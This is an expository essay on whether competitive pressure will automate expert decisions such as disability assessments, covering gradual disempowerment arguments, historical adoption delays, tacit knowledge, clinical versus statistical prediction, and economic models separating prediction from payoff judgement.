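In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe much the same pressure as Barnett and colleagues but see it as a danger. They expect people to gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight would be at a disadvantage against those that hand control to AI, and might eventually be unable to compete.

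They add several causes that the two-firm example leaves out. An employer who needs more experts has to wait years for people to train, but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such costs for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it. If medical assessors stopped training because they expected software to replace them, a benefits office might have to automate assessments even if the software turned out worse than hoped.

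Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments, which they say have three incentives to automate. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind states that rely on AI. Software can process cases around the clock and may cost less than officials. And software that a government controls doesn't take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, as officials can, so rulers might want it even if it saved no money.

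These pressures could strengthen each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits lobbying against rules that would slow it. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil revenue. Even a sensible remedy, such as paying everyone an income from AI profits, would leave people more dependent on a government they had less influence over.

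The paper argues from mechanisms and historical parallels, and it doesn't measure how strong each pressure is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technological progress continues without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the loss of human influence as the default outcome. They propose ways to measure and preserve that influence, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping its loss. Barnett and colleagues would regard these efforts as obstacles that competition will get past.

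### Offices without competitors

The two-firm example works because customers can leave. A disability claimant can't take the claim to a rival benefits office. A doctor needs a licence to practise from the body with legal authority to give one, and a person accused of a crime can't choose a cheaper court. Companies in a commercial dispute can often agree to use a private arbitrator or another country's courts, so parts of the legal system do face some competition.

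Public bodies face pressures other than competition. A finance ministry may cut an office's staff budget, or a backlog of claims may embarrass a minister, and either could lead the office to automate as quickly as a company would. But a minister can also hire more officials without bankrupting the office, and a legislature can require by law that a person make the decision.

Competition between states puts little pressure on such offices to automate. A country that keeps people on its benefit appeals pays more in wages and makes claimants wait longer, but it is unlikely to lose a war or an export industry as a result. The first of Kulveit and colleagues' three incentives is therefore much stronger for an air force than for a benefits office, while the second and third apply to both.

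However, a lack of competition doesn't necessarily protect human review. In the invoice example, the reviewing firm survived at first because clients knew what errors cost them and could choose the better service. A claimant who is wrongly refused has no other office to go to, and the error may even save the office money, so the office could drop a check that was well worth its cost without losing any claimants. A body without competitors may therefore replace human reviewers much later than a company would, or much sooner than well-informed customers would accept.

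### The occupations of 1950

One test of the maxim is to look back at jobs that seemed open to automation. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, traced what happened to the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. According to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017), automation had eliminated one, the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports from the same research that 32 occupations disappeared because demand for them fell, and five because their technology became obsolete.

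*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that, since 1980, occupations whose members use computers have grown faster than others, though partly at the other occupations' expense. The count of one leaves out occupations that became obsolete without being automated. In a later summary, Bessen gave the example of carriage makers, who lost their work because customers bought cars instead. Telegraph operators disappeared for a similar reason.

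The census finding is strong evidence that automation does not usually abolish whole occupations. It is weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues' argument. Most machines of the period could do only narrow tasks, so an occupation may have survived only because nobody could yet automate all of it. An occupation can also survive after one of its processes is fully automated. Automatic exchanges connected local telephone calls from start to finish without an operator, but a census would still have counted telephone operators long afterward because they handled other calls.

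The speed of adoption is better evidence, because it shows what happened once a suitable machine existed. Automatic elevators date from 1900, according to Fox News, but Americans took about five decades to become comfortable with them. Telephone companies were slow too. The first automatic exchange opened in 1892, yet *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a study of telephone operation in the United States, reports that only 332 of roughly 3,000 cities had begun to change over by 1940. In both cases, a machine that could do the work took half a century to come into general use, even though companies had an obvious reason to save on wages.

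Both changes eventually happened. Bryant Pond, a village in Maine, kept its hand-cranked telephones and its operators until 1983. A determinist can fairly cite both cases as evidence that change was delayed but not prevented.

### The pace of organisational change

Delays of this kind are central to another view of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they think the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by the machines. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention.

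Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but companies still have to test each drug on patients, which takes years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation, and they don't conclude that trials must always take that long. They also criticise people who defend institutions merely because those institutions already exist.

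Their position concerns the pace of change and leaves open how far automation will finally go, so it conflicts with the Mechanize essay less than it first appears to. The two sides differ more over what happens to a slow institution. In a competitive industry, a new company can organise itself around the machines from the start and take the old company's customers. Nobody can set up a rival drug regulator or constitutional court in the same way, so people have to change the existing one from within and can choose which of its delays to keep.

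A delay also matters more than the stream metaphor suggests. Fifty years is longer than most careers, and it gives a society time to decide how to share the gains or to learn which checks it misses after losing them.

### A claim without a date

"Delay is not prevention" is a fair reply to someone who points to a ten-year moratorium, but the same reply works against a delay of any length. The prediction that machines will eventually decide disability claims would be confirmed if they came to do so, yet no finite wait can refute it, even if officials still decide those claims in 2060 or 2160.

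The exceptions cause a similar difficulty. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power is an exception because it has substitutes, and cloning because its returns are slow. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the outcomes were known. To test the argument properly, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance which uses of AI give an overwhelming advantage.

People could make the claim testable by attaching a date to it, for example by predicting that no rich country will employ officials to decide disability claims after 2060. They could also measure how long competing firms keep people on a task after a machine has become as good and cheaper. If many firms did so for decades, and customers accepted the higher prices, competition would be weaker than the argument requires. A third test would compare neighbouring countries after one has removed human review from a process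 and the other has kept it. If the country that kept it was no poorer twenty years later, and had not lost businesses or residents, it would be hard to argue that refusing to automate that process makes a country fall behind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters,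 who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

The experts' dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, so they make it sound nearer than the experts expect. Multiplying the median answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. But AI was moving quickly relative to the panel's short-term forecasts. The median forecasts for the longest 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had already reached three hours and six minutes.

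Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know when full automation would happen, because the definition excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The system could also cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. At that price, an employer with enough qualified staff would lose money by replacing them, and competition would favour firms that kept their staff.

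## Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

An employer who wants to replace experienced staff with software has to get their knowledge into the software, but the staff may be unable to say what they know. The benefits official who trusts one medical report over another, for example, may be unable to explain why. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, gave the general claim its best-known form in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell".

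*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts Polanyi's first example, that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how. The police of the time had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines that a witness could assemble into a likeness. The witness could use it only by comparing each drawing with a remembered face, and nobody can explain how to do that either, so the kit does not make all of the witness's knowledge explicit. Written rules have the same limitation. An office manual might tell officials to give more weight to a doctor who knows the claimant well, but an official still has to recognise when a doctor does.

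### From a philosophical claim to a theory of automation

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane used Polanyi's claim to explain which jobs computers were changing. Computers take over routine tasks, but people keep the rest because programmers can't write rules for work that nobody can explain. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

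The theory explains why computers could do long multiplication, which people find hard, before they could tidy a cupboard. People invented arithmetic and logic to solve formal problems and wrote down the rules, but sight, balance and common sense evolved, so nobody had to write rules for them.

The theory also fits a change in American employment. Routine work was common in middle-skill jobs in sales, offices and factories, which fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Professional and managerial work grew, as did low-paid service work such as cleaning and personal care, which draws on different tacit skills. Autor also lists trade, offshoring and weaker unions as causes, so the figures support the theory but don't isolate the effect of computers.

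Engineers can sometimes automate a task without capturing the tacit skill. In 2014 car factories used robots to fit windscreens, but repair firms still employed technicians, because a damaged car is much less predictable than a new one on an assembly line. Autor calls the factory's method "environmental control", which means simplifying a machine's surroundings until it can do the task by following a fixed routine. A benefits office could do this by replacing the doctor's letter with a form that asks how many minutes the patient can sit. The software would have less to interpret, but the doctor would do more of the judging, and the office would lose any information that didn't fit the form.

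### Dreyfus and Collins on the limits of rules

When AI researchers were trying to program intelligence as rules for handling symbols, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a rule is useless until someone knows which situations it fits. A second rule could identify the situation, but it would need a third rule to determine when the second one applies, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and purposes and are already involved in a situation, so they see what matters in it without working it out.

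Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine without thinking about the speed. If expertise develops this way, an expert who tries to state rules may recite the ones that beginners use.

The expert systems of the 1980s tested this in practice. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned their answers into if–then rules and ran the rules on a computer. Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that these systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach, because the rules captured only the most regular part of what specialists knew. The cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date probably contributed too. Dreyfus was largely right about stated rules,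 but his argument applies much less to a machine that works without them. By 1992 he accepted that part of it did not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that there are three kinds of tacit knowledge, which stay unspoken for different reasons.

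Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that anyone needs it. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from written sources alone and that they needed contact with someone who had built one. In a benefits office, an example might be knowing that a certain clinic leaves a box blank when it means "no".

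Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can describe the forces, but a rider can't calculate them fast enough to balance that way. A computer can, and engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in it. A cyclist in traffic needs it to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead", and the same glance may mean something different in another city.

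According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins believed that people could make relational knowledge explicit and that machines could reproduce somatic skills, but he did not think either would be possible for collective knowledge in the foreseeable future. Language models have weakened his claim about collective knowledge. They have learned many social conventions, such as how a letter of condolence differs from a reminder to pay, because people have written so many examples. They are less likely to follow conventions that nobody wrote about, or that changed after developers collected the training text.

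### How a machine learns without stated rules

Autor uses the example of recognising a chair to explain how machines learn from examples. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but many chairs have no arms, and some have no legs. If the programmer loosens the definition to include them, some tables qualify too. A machine-learning program instead uses a large set of labelled pictures to work out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely.

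The same method could capture an official's sense of which medical reports to trust:

1. Collect past reports and note whether the official trusted each one.
2. Describe each report in numbers.
3. Give each number a weight, starting at zero.
4. Use the weights to estimate the probability that the official trusted a report.
5. Compare the estimate with what the official did, and change the weights to reduce the error.
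6. Repeat this many times, then test the program on reports it hasn't seen.

Suppose the program uses only two facts. Let x₁ be 1 if the doctor has known the claimant for years and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the report consists of stock phrases and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of trust is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b sets the starting level. Let y be 1 if the official trusted the report and 0 if not. After each report, the program adds y − p to b and to the weight of every fact that was present.

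With b and both weights at zero, the program gives every report a 0.5 probability of being trusted. The official trusted the first report, which a long-standing doctor wrote in plain words. The error is 0.5, so b and w₁ both rise to 0.5. The second report comes from a doctor who met the claimant once and used stock phrases. The program estimates 0.62, but the official did not trust the report, so w₂ falls to −0.62 and b to −0.12. The program would now give 0.59 to a report like the first and 0.32 to one like the second. Its estimates have begun to reflect the official's preferences, though nobody has stated them.

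A neural network does this with millions or billions of weights. It also learns which features of the text to use, so nobody has to choose features such as "stock phrases" in advance.

The program still needs a record of good examples. In this case it learns from the official's decisions, so it will also learn the official's mistakes. To do better than the official, it would have to learn from other evidence, such as whether claimants later managed to work.

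### Whether machines need to copy people

Autor described machine learning as a way for computers to infer the rules people tacitly apply. The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind thinks this repeats the old theory's mistake. His *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) lists tasks that machines began to do shortly after economists had considered them out of reach. The 2003 paper gave driving as an example, and an early kind of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a glimpse, and an app that could do it came out later that year.

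According to Susskind, economists had assumed that a machine must do a task the way a person does. He cites a Stanford system that recognises skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists do, using patterns it found in 129,450 past cases. Nothing suggests that dermatologists rely on the same patterns. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go players had traditionally considered this a terrible move, but AlphaGo won the game. A later version learned only by playing against itself for three days. Susskind therefore proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by following some routine, whether or not people work that way.

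Susskind is clearly right about Go, where the rules settle who has won and a program can find its own way of winning. A program that learns only from officials' rulings has no such independent score. It may use different patterns from the officials, but it can only be trained to give the same answers. "Routinisable" also predicts less than "routine" did, because Susskind says that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time but gives no general test for predicting which tasks will join it.

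### Learning an expert's rules by observation

Machines can sometimes state rules that experts follow but can't explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring. They used 700 conversations from an earlier project, each ending with a mistake by a pupil in grades one to five. Expert teachers had written the reply they would have given to each mistake. The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

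Cho and colleagues showed 320 of these conversations, with the replies of both novice and expert tutors, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. One of the resulting guides has eight steps, and the second is to acknowledge the pupil's effort.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read one of four guides, or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o rated their replies, and the experts' replies to the same mistakes, from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

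| Guide that the novices read | Experts' average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide reduced the experts' lead by 0.52 points more than the experts' own guide did, a statistically significant difference. The study was too small to show that novices who used the unrestricted guide had fully caught up with the experts, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.78 to 0.61.

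The replies improved mostly in how caring they were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60 percent of the replies written with the unrestricted guide began with something like "Good try". The experts' guide listed ten strategies and ten intentions, with encouragement as just one option, so it may have been harder to follow. In a separate test, where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general teaching tips from two college websites worked about as well overall as the guide it had extracted, though they produced less useful replies.

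Another weakness is that GPT-4o rated the replies. As a check, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of them, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. Using another company's model as the rater gave broadly similar results. But nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The method also needs a capable model. When Cho and colleagues repeated the reply-writing test with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the guides it extracted didn't improve its replies.

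The study is good evidence that an observer can describe some habits that experts leave out of their own explanations. Cheng argues that no observer, however good, could write down some other kinds of tacit knowledge. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he was pressing a moment before. All these quantities change continuously and affect one another. Collins had thought people could in principle spell out a bodily skill but could not use the rules fast enough. Cheng thinks if–then rules have the wrong structure for such knowledge, so adding more of them would not help.

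Cheng makes a similar argument about language models. If readable rules could describe everything a model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist.

The history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker, and a better one might still be possible. Knowledge can also be written down in other ways, such as differential equations, which describe quantities that change continuously and affect one another. Even if Cheng is right, the argument limits what people can explain, not what they can automate. Nobody can read a trained network as a set of rules, but engineers can copy its numbers to another machine, which will then perform the task just as well. Cheng accepts this and expects robots to acquire skills like Cook Ding's through practice.

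### Whether experts' judgement beats a formula

A benefits office would gain little by copying its officials' tacit judgement if a simple formula did better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether specialists who weigh the facts in their heads predict better than a formula that combines the same facts.

The earliest comparison he found came from the parole board of Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and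 Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided.

In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading about their interests, personality and home life. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

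Meehl had about 20 such comparisons by 1954. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a later correction turned the clinicians' one apparent win into a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the difference was about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, mechanical prediction won 64 studies, specialists won eight, and the other 64 were roughly equal. The specialists' eight wins had no obvious feature in common. Experience and professional training made little difference. In most of the studies, the specialists had more information than the formula.

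Recht explains why this result is close to inevitable when the score is an average. Suppose 100 claimants have identical records, and 70 of them will return to work. A formula that predicts "return" for all of them is right 70 times. An official who picks out 30 exceptions using only the record will be right about 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). To beat the formula, the official has to know something that isn't in the record. The formula relies on future claimants returning to work at the same 70 percent rate as past ones.

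Some of the formulas also depended on experts for their inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who would recover fully, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52 percent. But people had to rate the items, some of which were vague impressions of the patient. Experts may therefore be good at noticing facts even when a formula is better at combining them.

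Recht also points out that Meehl's comparison covers only cases where the question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and success is measured on average. The formula predicts an outcome but doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake would be. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Cho and colleagues' recent study compared GPT-4o with expert teachers on tutoring, an open-ended task. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points higher than the teachers' own when it used the unrestricted guide from the conversations. Without any guide, its replies scored about the same as the teachers'. The quality also varied less. GPT-4o again did the scoring, and the scores include how human a reply sounded. A single written reply is also a small part of tutoring, and a teacher in the room can see that a pupil is guessing or about to cry.

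### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to relying on formulas. If a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, a formula will predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. The formula doesn't account for the broken leg because such injuries are rare, even though the injury determines whether he goes.

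This seems to justify letting an official overrule the formula. When there are only two possible outcomes, overruling it helps if more than half of the official's changes are right. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, and an official overrules it on 50. If 30 of those changes are right, the total rises to 810. If the official picks the 50 at random, only about 10 will be right, and the total falls to about 770.

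Meehl accepted that specialists might notice such facts, but wanted to count how often their exceptions turned out to be right. Grove's studies give some reason for doubt. In most of them, specialists had extra information that could have revealed a broken leg, yet they rarely did better than the formula, perhaps because they treated many unimportant details as decisive. But the studies mostly compared specialists' predictions with a formula's, so they don't show what would happen if specialists overruled the formula only in rare, obvious cases.

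Language models weaken the objection because a model that reads a claimant's whole file can detect a sentence about a broken leg that a 21-item checklist would miss. The official keeps an advantage only when the file omits the fact or the model fails to identify its relevance.

### What stays tacit

Many facts are missing because nobody wrote them down, but an AI system could ask for them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had to find out what each column of an undocumented data table meant. The agent questioned employees one at a time, identified gaps in its understanding and followed up suggestions about whom to ask next. In 864 simulated runs, it recovered the complete description 94.9 percent of the time, and it could do so without reaching the only specialist who knew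 everything at the start.

All the employees in this test were language models. Real staff might have forgotten the answer, be too busy to reply, or hide what they know if they think the agent will replace them. Somebody would also have to check the answers. The agent was looking for facts that people could state when asked, which Collins would call relational knowledge, so it wouldn't help with skills that people can't describe.

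Local context is harder to collect because nobody knows in advance which parts of it will matter. An official might know that the only employer within reach of a claimant has no lift, or that a particular doctor writes "mild" when others would write "moderate". The office could record all such details, but this would cost money, and many of them would never affect a claim.

Norms also change. "Unable to work" meant something different before many employers allowed people to work from home, and a program that learned from older rulings would apply the older standard. Developers can retrain it or give it new instructions, but someone first has to notice the change and decide how far the standard should move, because earlier rulings can't supply the new standard.

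People usually pick up this kind of knowledge by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices do routine tasks for experts, accept lower pay in return for learning, and later become experts themselves. If a machine does the routine tasks more cheaply, experts need fewer novices and immediately produce more, but the next generation has fewer chances to learn. In Ide's model, competition leads to more automation of junior work than would be best for society.

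The economy ends up in one of three states, depending on the cost of machines and how much tacit knowledge it starts with. If machines are expensive enough, novices learn from experts often and growth is fastest. With moderate automation, growth continues more slowly. If experts take on very few novices, skills gradually disappear and growth stops.

Ide estimates the fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points, as

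Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where

- g is the growth rate before the change, which Ide sets at 2 percent;
- a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over;
- x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, set at 65 percent;
- θ (theta) measures how much experts differ in skill, set at 0.5;
- T is the number of years a person spends as a novice and then again as an expert, set at 20.

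If machines take over 5 percent of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. If they take over 30 percent, it falls by about 0.35 points. Ide combines the larger figure with another study's forecast that AI will bring a one-time 7 percent rise in productivity. The slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

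Ide presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out any inventions that AI makes possible, and they would be too high if much junior work teaches nothing. New technology might also make the old skills unnecessary.

There is some direct evidence that AI can weaken skills. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists, after getting used to working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths without it. They also cite a 2026 study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI assistance understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. In Ide's model, using AI as an adviser can help experts who learned too little as beginners, but it also gives beginners less reason to learn.

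New officials in a benefits office learn what an ordinary medical report looks like by working on simple claims. If software decides all of these claims, the office may later have too few people who can weigh doubtful evidence, and too few new rulings for the software to learn from when norms change. The office could keep giving trainees some of the simple claims, but it would have to count the extra cost as training, because the software could decide them for less.

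## Predicting an outcome and deciding what it is worth

Even if a formula estimates a claimant's chance of returning to work better than an experienced official can, the benefits office still has to weigh the harm of paying someone who could have worked against the harm of refusing someone who couldn't.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic model around this gap by dividing a decision into two parts. Prediction means using available data to estimate an unknown fact, called the state. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. Their later work calls this second part "payoff judgement", because "judgement" has many other meanings. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgement as assigning values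 to their consequences.

### A bank and a card payment

Their main example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is unsure, it also has to know what each kind of mistake would cost.

Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank L, refusing a legitimate one costs it C, and the probability of fraud is p. Refusing is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

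p > C / (C + L)

If L is $200 and C is $10, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 4.8 percent chance of fraud. If refusals annoy customers enough to raise C to $50, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The bank should refuse a payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same. To find C, someone has to learn how many refused customers complain, switch banks or get stranded at a petrol station.

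Standard decision theory treats such payoffs as known. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering them. They also assume that only people can do this, because in 2019 they saw no way for an AI to infer human payoffs beyond simple experiments in closed environments. The model's conclusions about human work depend on this second assumption.

### What prediction is worth without judgement

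The simplest version of the model has two possible states and two actions. The safe action yields S in either state. The risky action yields R if it suits the state and r if it doesn't. Before anyone has thought about it, the chance that the risky action suits a given state is v. In this example, R is 10, S is 4, r is −10 and v is 0.5.

Someone who has neither a prediction nor judgement would get 0 on average from the risky action, so they take the safe one and get 4. A perfect prediction does not help them, because they still don't know which action suits the state. As long as neither state is more than 70 percent likely, someone who knows all the payoffs but has no prediction takes the risky action only if it suits both states, which happens a quarter of the time, and gets 5.5 on average. Someone with both takes the risky action whenever it suits the actual state and gets 7 on average.

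| Average payoff | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement | 4 | 4 |
| Free, complete judgement | 5.5 | 7 |

In practice judgement takes time. Let λ be the chance that a person works out the answer in any one period, and δ the share of the payoff that survives each period of delay. The person can then expect to keep a share of the payoff equal to

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

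If the chance is one half and each delay reduces the value by a ninth, λ̂ is 0.9. Judging a correctly predicted state is then worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, still well above the safe payoff of 4.

### Three groups of cases

Real decisions involve many possible states. In a passage they label as speculation, Agrawal and colleagues suggest ordering the states from most to least common and dividing them into three groups.

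The most common states, such as a regular customer buying weekly groceries, come up so often that people already know the best action for each, and a programmer can code it. The machine can also identify less common states, but nobody has worked out the best action for them. For instance, a bank may be almost certain that a customer is paying a foreign undertaker after a death in the family, but nobody has considered how much harm a blocked card would do. These cases go to a person. The machine can't tell the rarest states apart, so nobody can match an action to each one. The best choice is then a default that works tolerably well on average, such as asking the customer to confirm the payment, and a machine can apply it as well as a person can.

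Suppose the three groups make up 60, 25 and 15 percent of cases.

| Group | Share of cases | Handled by | Payoff per case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, best action known | 60% | Machine | 7 | 4.2 |
| Predictable, best action unknown | 25% | Person | 6.3 | 1.575 |
| Unpredictable | 15% | Machine, using the default | 4 | 0.6 |

The total is 6.375 per case. If the office dismisses its staff, the middle group also gets the default, and the total falls to 4.2 + 1 + 0.6, or 5.8. Full automation is therefore better once human judgement costs more than 0.575 per case, averaged over all cases. Because people judge only a quarter of the cases, this equals 2.3 for each case a person handles.

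The sizes of the groups change in two ways as the technology develops. Better prediction moves cases out of the unpredictable group and into the middle one, where a person can do something useful. If 10 of the 15 percentage points move, people handle 35 percent of cases, and their work adds an average of 0.805 per case across all cases instead of 0.575. Programmers can also learn the best actions from people's past judgements, which moves cases from the middle group into the first. If 20 of the original 25 points move that way, people handle only 5 percent of cases. The limit of 2.3 per judged case stays the same, but the cost of recruiting and training the people who judge is spread over more cases in the first example and fewer in the second.

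### Why the most complex cases may be easier to automate

Agrawal and colleagues doubt that people generally keep the complex tasks, as economists often assume. A more complex environment has more possible states, so each is rarer and a given machine can identify a smaller share of them. More cases then get a default action, which is easy to program. By this reasoning, people mostly handle moderately unusual cases, and machines handle both the most routine and the most baffling ones.

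The baffling cases are easier to automate here because the machine and the person would both earn 4 on them, so removing the person loses nothing. The machine still does worse on these cases than on the routine ones, where it earns 7.

This depends on people being unable to find out more. If an official can call the specialist and learn why two medical reports conflict, the case is no longer unpredictable and joins the middle group. There also has to be a tolerable default. A bank can ask the customer to confirm a payment, but a benefits office that refuses every unpredictable claim may leave someone without income for a year. It might do better to pay such claims provisionally and review them later. Either way, a person has to make a payoff judgement to choose the default, but only once for thousands of cases.

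### Judgement that someone has to fix in advance

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), the same three economists later asked when a machine working alone would do better than a person with a good tool. They added a second human skill, opportunity judgement, which means noticing that something could be improved, as when a designer sees that a chair needs rethinking. A doctor who knows which treatment suits a diagnosis is using the first skill, payoff judgement.

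A worker in this model improves a piece of work in rounds and stops on failing to notice anything more to improve. Ignoring any cost of delay, the value of the whole process is

V = γ / (1 − γ) × (b − c)

where γ is the chance of noticing another improvement in each round, b is the average benefit of attempting one, and c is what the attempt costs. (In the paper b is itself a product, and one of its factors is payoff judgement.) An automated system needs someone to settle both kinds of judgement before the work begins, so it can't adapt to the case in hand. The model represents this by reducing γ and b.

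Small reductions in γ and b greatly reduce the total value produced. If γ is 0.8, a person makes four improvements on average. A system that is 10 percent less likely to notice each one makes only about 2.6, because the first failure ends the process. If b is 10 for the person and 9 for the system, the person produces a total of 40 and the system about 23, before costs. Even if the system costs nothing to run, it is the better choice only when the person's work costs more than about 4.2 per attempt.

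Suppose that cost is 5, so the system's net value is 23 and the person's is 20. If a better tool cuts the person's cost to 3, the person's net value rises to 28, which is more than the system's. Agrawal and colleagues call it a paradox that better tools for people can make full automation less attractive.

The paradox assumes that the automated system does not improve when the tool does. With AI, the model that assists the person is often the one that would replace them. If the same advance cut the system's shortfalls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the system would produce about 38 and easily outperform the person using the tool. The paper is more persuasive about the losses from inflexible judgement than about how technology will develop.

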